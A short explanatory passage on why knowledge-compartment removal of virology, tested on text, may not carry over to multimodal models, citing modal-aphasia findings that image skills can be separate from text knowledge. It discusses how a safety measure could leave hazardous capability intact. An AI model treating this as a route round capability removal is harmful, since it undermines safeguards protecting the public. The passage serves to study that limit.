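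The results from text may not carry over directly to multimodal models. To isolate virology in a model like Emu3, developers would have to label diagrams and micrographs as well as papers. A compartment trained only on labeled papers might not absorb unlabeled pictures of the same subject, even though SGTM's compartment absorbed unlabeled Spanish. In experiments on modal aphasia, Janus-Pro and Harmon learned to draw faces that they couldn't describe, so what a model learns from pictures can be largely separate from what it learns from text. Deleting the compartment might then leave a model that can no longer explain a laboratory procedure but can still draw it.
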